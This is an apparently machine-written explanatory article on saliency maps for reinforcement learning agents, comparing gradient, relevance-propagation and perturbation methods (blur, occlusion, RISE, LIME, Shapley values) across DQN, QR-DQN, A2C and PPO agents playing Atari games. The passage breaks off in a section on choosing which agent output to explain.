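# Model-agnostic saliency for reinforcement learning policies, and its use in comparing learning algorithms

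## Policies, learning algorithms and saliency maps

A saliency map is a picture that shows how much each part of an input affects what a computer system does with it. In reinforcement learning the system is an agent, such as a program that plays a video game, and the map usually appears as patches of colour over a frame of the game. Researchers make these maps because most modern agents are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about how an agent plays by reading them. The game score measures how well an agent plays, but two agents can reach the same score while depending on different things on the screen. Saliency maps are one way to look for such differences, including those between agents trained by different procedures. Some methods for making the maps need access to the inside of the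 network, but model-agnostic methods need only its inputs and outputs, so in principle one procedure can handle any agent.

### Reinforcement learning, with Breakout as the example

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from reward rather than from worked examples. At each time step, the agent takes an action, the environment moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the usual formal version, in which the agent's goal is to maximise its expected return, the total reward still to come. A discount factor, γ, makes distant rewards count for less than near ones. Often the agent receives only partial information about the state, called an observation.

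The Atari 2600 game Breakout illustrates all of these parts. The player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, and every brick the ball knocks out adds to the score. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) set up such games as a learning problem in a form that is still used. The state is the emulator's internal memory, which the agent never receives. The observation is the last four screen frames, each converted to grey and then shrunk and cropped to 84 by 84 pixels, for a total of 28,224 numbers. The program stacks four frames because a single frame does not show which way the ball is moving. The actions are to move left, move right, launch the ball or do nothing. The reward is the change in score, which Mnih and colleagues reduced to plus or minus one during training, so that a brick worth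 many points counted no more than a brick worth one.

A policy, written π, is the function a trained agent follows to map an observation to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The action-value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on. The state-value $V(s)$ is the expected future reward from following the policy starting in $s$. The advantage is the difference between them, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$. Suppose the ball is falling to the left of the paddle, and the policy goes left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. If going left has an action-value of 5 and going right has an action-value of 0, the state-value is 4, the advantage of left is +1 and the advantage of right is −4.

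### What the four algorithms learn

A learning algorithm is the procedure used to train a policy. After training, the policy is a network with fixed weights, and a saliency method examines that network. DQN, QR-DQN, A2C and PPO recur in comparisons on Atari games. Their networks can have mostly the same architecture. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) gave all four the same three image-processing layers followed by the same layer of 512 units, and varied only the final layer.

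A deep Q-network (DQN) learns action-values. It has one output per action, so a Breakout agent's network returns four numbers, each a prediction of future reward rather than a probability. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the prediction $Q(s,a)$ and a target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. The algorithm draws its training examples at random from a replay memory of past experience (Mnih and colleagues kept the latest million frames). The agent takes the action with the highest predicted value, except for an occasional random move to explore.

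QR-DQN keeps this scheme but learns the spread of possible returns as well as their average. In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017) had the network output a set of quantiles for each action. Each quantile is a value that the true return falls below with a given frequency. Quantile regression estimates these values with an asymmetric loss. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss weights returns above the estimate nine times as heavily as returns below it, which pushes the estimate up until nine in ten returns fall below it. With their 200 quantiles per action, a Breakout agent outputs 800 numbers. The spread describes chance in the game, not uncertainty in the network's estimates. To act, the agent averages each action's quantiles and takes the action with the highest mean, so the spread affects what the network learns but not, directly,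 which action it chooses.

A2C learns a policy directly. It derives from A3C, which Mnih, Badia and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The network has two outputs, the actor and the critic, on top of shared layers. The actor produces one raw score, or logit, per action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The critic produces a single number, the state-value. After a few steps of play, the algorithm estimates the advantage of what the agent did by adding the rewards received to the critic's value for the state reached, then subtracting the critic's value for the starting state. A positive estimate raises the probability of that action and a negative one lowers it. A2C gets varied experience from many copies of the game running in parallel rather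 than from a replay memory. Unlike action-values, logits have meaning only relative to one another, since adding the same amount to every logit leaves the policy unchanged.

PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, has the same kinds of output as A2C, logits and a state-value, but updates the weights differently. A2C uses each batch of experience for one update, whereas PPO makes several passes over the batch. Repeated passes could ruin the policy if unrestrained, so PPO limits the ratio between the new and old probability of each action. With the usual setting, the objective offers no further gain once the ratio has moved outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 in the favoured direction. Schulman and colleagues used the same network architecture for A2C and PPO in their Atari tests, so the trained networks differ only in the values of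 their weights.

| Algorithm | What it learns | Output for Breakout's four actions | How the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Action-values | 4 values | Takes the highest value |
| QR-DQN | Quantiles of the return for each action | 4 × 200 quantiles | Takes the highest mean |
| A2C | A policy and a state-value | 4 logits and 1 state-value | Draws from the softmax probabilities |
| PPO | A policy and a state-value | 4 logits and 1 state-value | Draws from the softmax probabilities |

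### Four routes to a saliency map

A saliency map gives each part of an observation a score for how much it affects a chosen output of the agent. The map depends on which output is chosen. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) made separate maps for the actor and the critic of an A3C agent playing Breakout. Strong Breakout agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, after which the ball bounces around above the bricks and scores quickly. Shortly before the tunnelling began, the critic's map showed fairly little saliency. Twenty frames later, saliency was high at the far left of the wall, and it stayed high there for the next 70 frames. Greydanus and colleagues took this as a sign that the agent had switched into a "tunneling mode", though they did not test that interpretation by altering the wall.

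Gradient saliency requires the least computation, because a single backward pass through the network yields the gradient for every pixel. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) developed it for image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. *A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) gives their formula as $s_i = \partial S_c / \partial x_i$, where $S_c$ is the network's score for class $c$ before softmax and $x_i$ is one input feature, usually a pixel. For a game-playing agent, an action-value or a logit replaces the class score. A large gradient means that a small change in the pixel would change the output a lot. The resulting maps tend to be noisy. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes one common remedy, Grad-CAM, which weights the feature maps of a late layer by their average gradients and produces a coarser, smoother map. Greydanus and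 colleagues made the more basic objection that a step along the gradient tends to lead away from realistic images, so the map may describe changes that could never occur in the game.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it divides up the output instead of measuring sensitivity. It starts with the output value and shares it among the units of the layer below, then shares each of those amounts among the layer below that, until it reaches the pixels. Beylier and colleagues state the general rule as

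$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j .$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ measures how much unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$, for instance the activation of unit $i$ times the connecting weight. If a unit with relevance 10 received contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below, those units get relevances of 7.5 and 2.5. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer.

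Gradients and LRP can disagree even on a trivial network. For an output $y = 2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 10$, so that $y = 1$, the gradients are 2 and 0.1, which ranks $x_1$ far above $x_2$. LRP with activation-times-weight contributions gives all the relevance to $x_2$, because $x_1$ added nothing to this output. Neither is wrong, because the gradient measures how a small change in each input would affect the output, while LRP measures how much each input contributed to its present value. LRP also has several versions, and the choice can matter for dark game screens. At the first layer, Beylier and colleagues used a rule that shares relevance by squared weights alone, so a black pixel with value zero can still receive some.

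Some researchers instead build the explanation into the agent. An attention unit inside the network assigns a weight to each region of the image and multiplies that region's features by it, and the weights can serve as a saliency map. The network must be designed with this unit before training begins, so the method cannot explain an existing, ordinary DQN agent. Adding the unit produces a different agent.

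Perturbation methods change part of the observation to remove the information there, run the agent again, and score the part by how far the output moved. An early version slid a grey patch across a photograph and recorded how a classifier's confidence fell. Greydanus and colleagues blurred small regions of the game screen. In the toy network above, setting $x_2$ to zero drops the output from 1 to 0, while setting $x_1$ to zero does nothing because it is already zero. Setting $x_1$ to 1 would triple the output, so the score depends on the replacement value. The method is also slow. Greydanus and colleagues computed a score every five pixels across and down an 80 by 80 frame, so each map took about 256 runs of the network, whereas a gradient map needs one forward and one backward pass.

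### What "model-agnostic" means

A model-agnostic method uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, not its weights, gradients or hidden activations (the numbers that intermediate layers compute). The documentation of xaitk-saliency, a software toolkit for making saliency maps, uses the term in the same sense and lists a neural network, a decision tree and a random number generator as possible systems to study. Perturbation methods can be model-agnostic, but methods that rely on gradients, LRP or built-in attention cannot.

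This property is different from independence from the learning algorithm, though the two are easily confused. A gradient method works on agents trained with DQN, QR-DQN, A2C or PPO, since all four train differentiable networks, and Beylier and colleagues applied gradients and LRP to all four. But the method needs the network's weights, so it would fail on a decision-tree policy or on an agent available only through a remote interface. Conversely, a perturbation method that compares logits doesn't need the weights, but it cannot run unchanged on a DQN agent, which has no logits.

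A method that changes the input is not necessarily model-agnostic. Beylier and colleagues adapted the blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues to check their LRP results, but measured how blurring changed the 512-unit layer just before the output. They chose that layer because it was comparable across the four algorithms, whose final outputs differ. This made the method easier to apply evenly across algorithms, but it was no longer model-agnostic because it relied on a hidden layer.

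Methods that use logits are harder to classify. Greydanus and colleagues scored each region by the change in the actor's logits, which gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. Their method is listed among the black-box algorithms in xaitk-saliency, which is correct if the agent returns its logits. If the agent returns only a joystick move, the logits are hidden activations, and a method that reads them is not model-agnostic. An investigator then has only cruder evidence. If the policy samples its moves, the investigator can present the same observation many times and count how often each move occurs. If a DQN agent always takes its highest-valued action, each perturbation shows only whether the move changed. A claim that a method is model-agnostic is therefore incomplete unless it states which numbers the agent returns.

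A saliency map made from the critic's output may not explain the actor's choices. In the usual Atari version of A2C, the actor and critic share layers, and the state-value is a second output of the same network. But they can be entirely separate networks, as in the robotics experiments of Schulman and colleagues. One can still perturb the observation and record how a separate critic's estimate changes without access to the inside of either network, so the method is model-agnostic with respect to the critic. However, the resulting map describes the critic, which helped train the actor but plays no part in choosing moves afterwards. The critic's value might depend heavily on the game score, for example, even if the score has no effect on where the paddle goes. A finished agent may also come without its critic, in which case there is no state-value to read.

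Memory is the clearest failure of the three. The agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied received one frame at a time and kept a record of earlier inputs in an LSTM, a type of recurrent layer. To see when this record mattered, they shrank its values by 1% and measured the change in the policy. The effect in Pong and Breakout was largest just before the ball met the paddle, though they called the result preliminary and noted that the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test measures only outputs, but it changes a hidden activation, so it is not model-agnostic. A model-agnostic method can instead alter an earlier frame and replay the whole sequence, so that the change reaches the memory through the input. This procedure also works on an agent that receives four stacked frames and has no memory, to which the LSTM test can't be applied.

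## Removing information from an observation

A trained network needs a number in every input position, so an investigator who removes a pixel has to put another value in its place. The choice of replacement affects what the saliency map measures. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 removal-based explanation methods and found that each is defined by three choices: how to remove a feature, which output to watch, and how to turn the results into scores. A feature can be a pixel, a patch of the screen, an object, or one number in a list of sensor readings.

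Some notation makes the methods easier to compare. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the agent's output when the features in the set $S$ keep their true values and replacements fill all the other positions. The simplest score for feature $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is how far the output falls when feature $i$ alone disappears. Sliding patches, local blurs and object masking all remove one thing at a time in this way. RISE, LIME and the Shapley value remove many combinations of features and summarise the results.

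### Patches and blurs

In occlusion, the investigator slides a square patch of one colour across the frame and records the agent's output at each position. For a DQN agent, the usual output is the action-value of the move the agent chose on the untouched frame. If covering the ball lowers that value from 5 to 2, the pixels under the patch get a score of 3. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, applied the method to DQN agents in four games. They computed 1 minus the new action-value instead of the fall in action-value, but the two scores differ by the same constant at every position, so they give the same map after rescaling.

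The colour of the patch matters. Greydanus and colleagues objected that a grey square adds colour and edges to the image, and so might raise a classifier's confidence that a photograph contains an elephant. Black is a more natural choice for Atari, since most of the games have a dark background. But a black patch over the wall in Breakout looks like a gap in the bricks, and a policy that aims at gaps might respond to the apparent gap rather than to the missing information about the wall.

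Investigators sometimes choose a replacement colour without noticing. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (2021) points out that multiplying a preprocessed image by a mask of zeros and ones replaces the hidden pixels with whatever colour becomes zero after preprocessing. That colour is black if the preprocessing scales pixels to between 0 and 1, whereas the replacement is the average frame if the preprocessing subtracts the average frame. The same line of code therefore removes information in different ways for agents with different preprocessing.

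Greydanus and colleagues tried to avoid hard edges by blurring a small region. They wrote the altered frame as

$$\Phi(I_t,i,j) = I_t \odot \big(1 - M(i,j)\big) + A(I_t,\sigma_A) \odot M(i,j).$$

Here $I_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $A(I_t,\sigma_A)$ is a blurred copy of the whole frame, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M(i,j)$ gives every pixel a weight between 0 and 1, following a bell curve centred on position $(i,j)$. The weight is the share of the pixel's new value that comes from the blurred copy, and the rest comes from the original. Greydanus and colleagues gave the bell a variance of 25, which is a standard deviation of 5 pixels. If the bell peaks at 1, the blurred copy supplies 61% of a pixel five steps from the centre and 14% of a pixel ten steps away. The blur itself has a standard deviation of 3 pixels, so a lone white pixel keeps about 2% of its brightness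 and the rest spreads over its surroundings. A ball becomes a faint smudge, which Greydanus and colleagues interpret as making the policy less certain about where the ball is.

For the actor, the score at position $(i,j)$ is half the squared distance between the two sets of logits:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \rVert^2,$$

where $\pi_u$ stands for the logits, $I_{1:t}$ for the frames up to time $t$, and $I'_{1:t}$ for the same frames with the blur applied to the last one. If blurring lowers the logit for left by 1, raises the logit for right by 1 and leaves the others alone, the score is ½(1 + 1) = 1. Squaring discards the sign, so a blur that makes left more likely can get the same score as one that makes it less likely.

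Blurring also removes some things better than others. It hides a small ball, but it barely changes the middle of a broad area of even brightness, such as a blank wall. Covert and colleagues make this objection with the example of a mountain in a photograph. They argue that blurring does not fully remove a feature, because the altered image still depends on the pixels that were supposed to be missing. A low score for a large object may therefore mean only that the blur was too weak to hide it.

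### Whole objects

A patch or a blur ignores where one object ends and another begins. Li, Sycara and Iyer proposed removing whole objects in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The method starts by finding the objects. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, used template matching, in which a program slides a small stored picture of, say, a ghost across the frame and measures how similar each position is. They then painted over each object $o$ with the background colour and calculated

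$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a),$$

where $s_o$ is the state without the object. A positive $w$ means the object raises the predicted reward of the chosen action, and a negative $w$ means it lowers it. In Ms. Pac-Man one might expect pellets to be positive and a nearby ghost to be negative, a distinction that a squared score would lose.

*Transparency in Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks* (Sundar, 2018) does not use the stored pictures. Sundar's program divided the frame into regions of similar brightness or colour, merged any region smaller than five pixels into a neighbour, and treated the remaining regions as objects. It removed an object by replacing each pixel, from the edge inwards, with a weighted average of the known pixels nearby. Sundar also reversed the sign of the score, so negative values marked objects that supported the chosen move. In one Ms. Pac-Man frame where the agent went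 left, the pellets above and to the left supported the move. In Frostbite, a game of jumping between ice floes, the agent gave almost no weight to floes it had already collected.

Object maps contain only the objects that the object finder detects. If it has no template for the score display, the map cannot show the score as salient, however much the policy depends on it. Replacing an object also requires guessing what lies behind it, which is easy on a black background and hard on a detailed one.

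Iyer and colleagues argued that people would find object maps easier to understand than pixel maps, but their experiment with 40 participants gave this only weak support, and no group worked from pixel maps. Participants watched a clip of Ms. Pac-Man and then judged whether a set of maps belonged to it. They were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Participants who predicted the agent's next move from object maps were right 58.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for those who used plain screenshots, a difference that was not significant.

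### RISE and LIME

RISE hides many parts of the image at once, in random combinations. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, developed it for image classifiers. On a 224 by 224 photograph, the procedure starts with a 7 by 7 grid and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid smoothly to 256 by 256 and cuts out a 224 by 224 window at a random offset, so that the cell boundaries fall in different places each time. Multiplying the photograph by the resulting mask dims the parts that are off. After running the network on $K$ masked copies, the investigator calculates the score of pixel $\lambda$ as

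$$S(\lambda) = \frac{1}{K\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{k=1}^{K} f(I \odot M_k)\, M_k(\lambda),$$

where $f$ is the chosen output, $M_k(\lambda)$ is how visible mask $k$ leaves the pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility. In effect, the score is the average output over the masks that leave the pixel visible.

In a RISE map, an irrelevant pixel scores the average action-value over the masks, not zero. Suppose an agent's action-value depends only on whether the ball is visible, and is 6 when it is and 4 when it isn't. The ball's pixels score 6, and a pixel in an empty corner scores 5 because the ball is visible in half of the masks that show the corner. The ball's importance is the difference between 6 and 5, so comparing two RISE maps requires knowing the background level of each.

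Petsiuk and colleagues started from a coarse grid because switching single pixels on and off at random can change a network's output sharply for reasons unrelated to the picture's content, and because it creates far too many possible masks to sample well. The coarse grid limits resolution. On an 84 by 84 game frame, a 7 by 7 grid has cells 12 pixels wide, much larger than the ball in Breakout. The random offsets soften the boundaries, but the ball still shares much of its score with its surroundings. Sampling also adds noise, which Petsiuk and colleagues found worst in images with objects of very different sizes. RISE is still used as a black-box baseline. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, a 2026 study of inspection networks, ran it with 4,000 masks on an 8 by 8 grid to separate the effect of a network's architecture from that of the explanation method.

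LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced for classifiers of any kind, also hides random combinations but summarises them differently. A segmentation program first divides the image into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. Each altered image then corresponds to a list $z'$ of ones and zeros, one per superpixel, where zero means that grey replaces the superpixel. Finally, LIME looks for the weights $w$ that best predict the network's outputs from these lists:

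$$\min_w \sum_{z'} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2 + \Omega(w).$$

Here $z$ is the altered image and $f(z)$ is the network's output for it. The factor $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original image $x$ grows, so lightly altered images count for more. The term $\Omega(w)$ penalises complicated explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues used it to limit the number of superpixels with nonzero weight, to ten in their photograph example. *GLIME* (2023) gives a version for images that penalises the sum of squared weights instead. The weight of each superpixel is its saliency.

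A linear formula can only approximate the network near one image, and Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail even there if the network is strongly non-linear. They also note that the choice of features limits what an explanation can express. If a classifier labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tint, greying out superpixels won't reveal this. In an Atari game, superpixels in a single frame can't capture the ball's speed either, because it depends on the ball's positions in several frames. If the segmentation program puts the ball in the same superpixel as the dark space around it, the two share one score. Huber and colleagues tried three common segmentation programs on their agents for this reason.

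### Joint angles and other vector observations

Many agents receive a list of numbers instead of an image. A walking robot's observation might contain the angle and speed of each joint, the height of its body and a reading from each foot. Patches and blurs don't work here because neighbouring numbers in the list may be unrelated. Replacing a number with zero may not remove information either, since a knee angle of zero may mean that the leg is straight.

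Using values from other observations avoids this problem. To hide the knee angle, the investigator replaces it with the angle from another moment of the robot's walk, runs the policy, and averages the output over many such replacements. SHAP is a family of methods that combines this kind of averaging with the Shapley value, and its standard software replaces values this way by default, according to Covert and colleagues. Saulières describes a system that explains an agent's action with a saliency map for the image part of its observation and with SHAP for the vector part.

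The borrowed value may not fit the rest of the observation. The draw might give a robot in mid-stride the knee angle of one that has fallen over. On a game screen, a patch borrowed from another frame could contain a second ball. The alternative is to draw only from moments that resemble the present one in every feature still visible. Covert and colleagues write the two schemes as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

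where $x_S$ are the visible values and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for the hidden ones. They call these the marginal and the conditional version. For a policy, *BXRL* (2026) gives the conditional version as

$$\pi_C(a \mid s) = \sum_{s'} p^{\pi}(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(a \mid s').$$

One way to remove the features outside $C$ is to average the policy's action probabilities over the states $s'$ that share the visible features $C$ with the current state, weighting each state by how often the agent visits it.

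The two versions can give the same input different scores. Suppose a robot has two knee sensors that always give the same reading, and the network uses the first and ignores the second. Hiding the first sensor with marginal draws makes its reading random, which changes the output, so the sensor correctly gets a high score. However, the network then receives contradictory readings, which would never happen in practice. Conditional draws keep the readings consistent, because the visible second sensor determines the value of the first. The output therefore doesn't change, and the first sensor gets a score of zero even though the network uses it.

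Covert and colleagues favour the conditional version because it is the only one consistent with the standard rules of probability, though they cite work that defends the marginal one. Marginal draws are better for finding which inputs the network's calculation uses, and conditional draws for finding which inputs carry information that the others lack. The conditional version is also much harder to compute. Two moments of a robot's walk almost never share the same angles, so the investigator needs a second model to estimate which hidden values are plausible, and errors in that model affect the saliency map.

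Some numbers in an observation only make sense together. Control tasks often encode an angle as its cosine and sine, so 60 degrees becomes 0.5 and 0.87. Setting only the sine to zero leaves 0.5 and 0, which describes no angle because the squares of a cosine and a sine must add up to 1. It is safer to treat the pair as one feature and replace both numbers at once.

### Stacked frames and the cost of a map

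An agent that receives four stacked frames has four copies of most objects in its input. Blurring the ball only in the newest frame leaves three frames that still show where it was heading. Blurring the same spot in all four frames may hide a moving ball in one frame and miss it in the rest. Object masking can remove the ball from every frame as it moves, but the object detector then has to run on each frame. Iyer and colleagues detected objects in the newest frame only. Making a separate saliency map for each frame avoids the choice of which frames to alter and shows which moment mattered, but it takes four times as much computation.

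A similar problem affects the LSTM agents of Greydanus and colleagues, because the blur changed only the current frame and left the memory of earlier ones intact. When the ball approached the agent's paddle in Pong, saliency was high on the paddle and very low on the ball. Greydanus and colleagues explained that the ball moves predictably, so the agent needs to check it only occasionally. The low score therefore means that one more view of the ball added little to what was already in memory, not that the agent could play without the ball.

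Every altered input needs its own run of the network. Greydanus and colleagues used 256 runs for each map, one for each blur position on a 16 by 16 grid, and enlarged the coarse result to full size. Scoring every pixel would have taken 6,400 runs. For their videos, they used three episodes of 2,000 frames for each game, or about 1.5 million runs per game. The runs are independent, so a graphics processor can do many at once. In their agents, each run served both the actor's map and the critic's.

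| Method | Example setting | Altered inputs per map |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding patch | Petsiuk and colleagues: 64 by 64 patch, moved 8 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 image | 441, if the patch stays inside the image |
| Local blur | Greydanus and colleagues: every 5 pixels of an 80 by 80 frame | 256 |
| Object masking | Iyer and colleagues: one alteration per object | The number of objects |
| LIME | Petsiuk and colleagues, for comparison with RISE | 1,000 |
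| RISE | Petsiuk and colleagues: two classifiers | 4,000 and 8,000 |

Iyer and colleagues count two runs per object, one with the object and one without. One run on the untouched frame is enough for all the objects, so ten objects need only eleven runs. The time also depends on the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large image classifier with LIME, but under three seconds to explain one from a random forest (a collection of decision trees) using 5,000 samples on a laptop. Atari networks are small compared with that image classifier, so the number of frames is usually the larger problem.

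### Frames the game could never show

During training, a game-playing network receives only frames from the game. Training adjusts its weights until its outputs on those frames are useful, but does not directly constrain its outputs on other inputs. A frame with a smudge in place of the ball, or with half the screen blacked out by a RISE mask, is off-distribution, meaning that it falls outside the range of inputs the network was trained on.

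A high saliency score is ambiguous because blurring can produce an image unlike any the network has processed before. Suppose blurring the ball lowers the value of moving left from 5 to 2. The value may have dropped because the policy uses the ball's position and the blur removed it. It may also have dropped because the network had never processed a smudge and produced an arbitrary number. In that case, the score measures a reaction to the smudge and may have little to do with normal play. Low scores are also ambiguous, since an odd reaction to the smudge can happen to cancel the effect of a real loss of information.

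Petsiuk and colleagues give an example from image classification. If an oval piece of a photograph appears on a plain background, a classifier may confidently label it a balloon, whatever the piece contains, because it responds to the outline of the visible region. A game agent could make similar mistakes. A network that has learned to avoid small bright shapes might misidentify the visible fragment of a partly hidden object as an enemy missile.

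The network's response to a strange frame is still a fact about the network, so a blurred patch is a reasonable test of how a robot's policy behaves when its camera lens is dirty. Using the same score to explain what the policy did on a clean frame is harder to justify, because the score then has to measure the effect of the ball rather than the effect of the blur.

Several methods reduce the problem, but each has a drawback. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic content, but it may invent details. Inpainting an object on a black background usually produces a believable frame, but it works only for objects that the object finder can detect. Hiding parts of the input at random during training teaches the network to treat a blank as missing information. Covert and colleagues include a method of this kind in their catalogue, but it cannot explain an agent already trained without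 such blanks. An investigator can also repeat the analysis with several kinds of perturbation, which is worthwhile because Huber and colleagues found that the choice of perturbation affected their results.

Even a realistic edited frame can mislead, because removing an object can give the agent new information, and often does in games where a missing object has a meaning. In Breakout, painting over the ball produces a frame that also appears in normal play, between losing one ball and launching the next, when the right move is to launch. If the agent's preference for moving left disappears, the reason may be that the frame matches the start of a new ball, rather than that the agent lacks the current ball's position.

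### Redundant cues and the Shapley value

Removing one feature at a time fails when two features carry the same information. For example, suppose a driving game signals a left turn with both an arrow on the road and a flashing light, and a policy turns left if it receives either. Let $v$ be 1 if the policy turns left given the visible cues, and 0 if it doesn't. Then $v(\text{none}) = 0$ and $v(\text{arrow}) = v(\text{light}) = v(\text{both}) = 1$. Hiding the arrow leaves the light visible, so the policy still turns and the arrow scores 1 − 1 = 0. The light scores 0 for the same reason. The saliency map therefore marks both cues as irrelevant, even though the policy stops turning left when both are hidden.

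Adding one cue at a time to an empty screen gives the opposite error. Each cue alone makes the policy turn, so each scores 1, and the scores add up to twice the total effect.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members, avoids both errors by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. If the arrow arrives first, it raises $v$ from 0 to 1 and gets credit of 1, and the light then adds nothing. If the light arrives first, the credits are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each cue gets ½. In general, the value for feature $i$ is

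$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1} \Big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big).$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of the other features. The bracket on the right is what feature $i$ adds to that set, and the factors in front give each set size the same total weight. For the arrow, $n = 2$ and the only sets are the empty one and the light alone, so

$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

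The appeal of the formula is that no other satisfies all of the following axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the output with everything visible and with everything hidden. In the example, ½ + ½ = 1.
- **Symmetry:** two features that add the same amount to every set get the same score.
- **Dummy:** a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
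- **Additivity:** if the output is the sum of two quantities, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the two.

The axioms guarantee a consistent division of credit, but the credits don't describe everything about a policy. Suppose a second policy turns left only if it receives both cues, so that $v(\text{both}) = 1$ and the other three values are 0. Whichever cue is added last gets all the credit, so each cue again averages ½. The two policies therefore have the same Shapley values, even though the first still turns left after losing either cue and the second does not. Single removal distinguishes them, scoring each cue 0 for the first policy and 1 for the second. A study of how missing information affects a policy should report both measures.

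RISE and LIME also detect the redundant cues, because they hide features in combination. If each cue is visible in half the masks, RISE gives the arrow a score of 1, because the policy always turns when the arrow is visible. An irrelevant feature scores ¾, because at least one cue is visible in three masks out of four. This difference shrinks with more redundant cues, and with three cues an irrelevant feature scores ⅞. A LIME-style linear fit that weights all four combinations equally and includes a constant term gives each cue ½, though LIME gives more weight to lightly altered images, which would change the numbers.

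The exact Shapley value is slow to compute because it requires evaluating $2^n$ sets for $n$ features. Ten objects require 1,024 runs, and twenty require about a million. For the 256 blur positions on a single Atari frame, the number of sets has 78 digits. Grouping pixels into objects or superpixels reduces $n$, but beyond about twenty features most researchers have to estimate the value from a sample.

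The simplest way to estimate Shapley values is to shuffle the features into a random order, reveal them one at a time, and record how much each changes the output. The average change for each feature approaches its Shapley value over many shuffles. With twenty objects, 200 shuffles take about 4,000 runs, which is similar to RISE. For the arrow, each shuffle gives either 0 or 1, so the estimate would typically be off by about 0.05 after 100 shuffles, and halving that error takes four times as many. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead samples sets of features directly, in proportion to their weights in the Shapley formula. For a single feature, this means picking a set size at random and then a random set of that size. KernelSHAP, the standard general-purpose version of SHAP, fits a linear formula to a sample of sets, as LIME does, with weights chosen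 to produce Shapley values.

Sampling can still draw any set of features, but a shortcut that excludes some sets can reintroduce the original error. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) criticises a 2022 method for taking such a shortcut. The method trained a policy and a value function on partly hidden inputs, and it limited how many features could be hidden at once to keep training stable, so its scores no longer satisfy the axioms. In the driving game, if only one cue could be hidden at a time, the policy would always turn left and the data would not show that the cues mattered.

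The Shapley formula works with any output that depends on which features are visible. SVERL, from *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), applies it to the reward an agent earns as well as to its choice of action. But every $v(S)$ still depends on how the investigator fills in the hidden features. The Shapley value hides half of the features on average, and some of the sets it needs hide nearly all of them. If black replaces the hidden features, many of the agent's outputs come from almost empty screens. The formula can therefore make the off-distribution problem worse, even though it solves the redundancy problem.

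## Choosing which output of the agent to explain

Hiding the ball in Breakout can change the logits for the four moves, the probabilities computed from them, the state-value, and eventually the number of bricks the agent knocks out. A perturbation method computes a saliency score from one of these changes, and the choice can reverse the saliency ranking of the objects on the screen. In the formulas below, $s$ is the original observation, $s'$ is the same observation after a perturbation, and $\hat a$ is the action the agent chose in $s$.

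### The whole policy and the state-value

The logit score of Greydanus and colleagues is half the squared distance between the logits before and after a blur. It measures how much the blurred region affects the policy as a whole, rather than its effect on the chosen action. Suppose a Space Invaders agent is about to fire, and blurring one alien swaps the logits for left and right but leaves the logit for firing unchanged. The alien gets a high score, although it had no effect on the decision to fire. The score is therefore less useful for explaining why the agent fired than for finding which parts of the screen the policy responds to.

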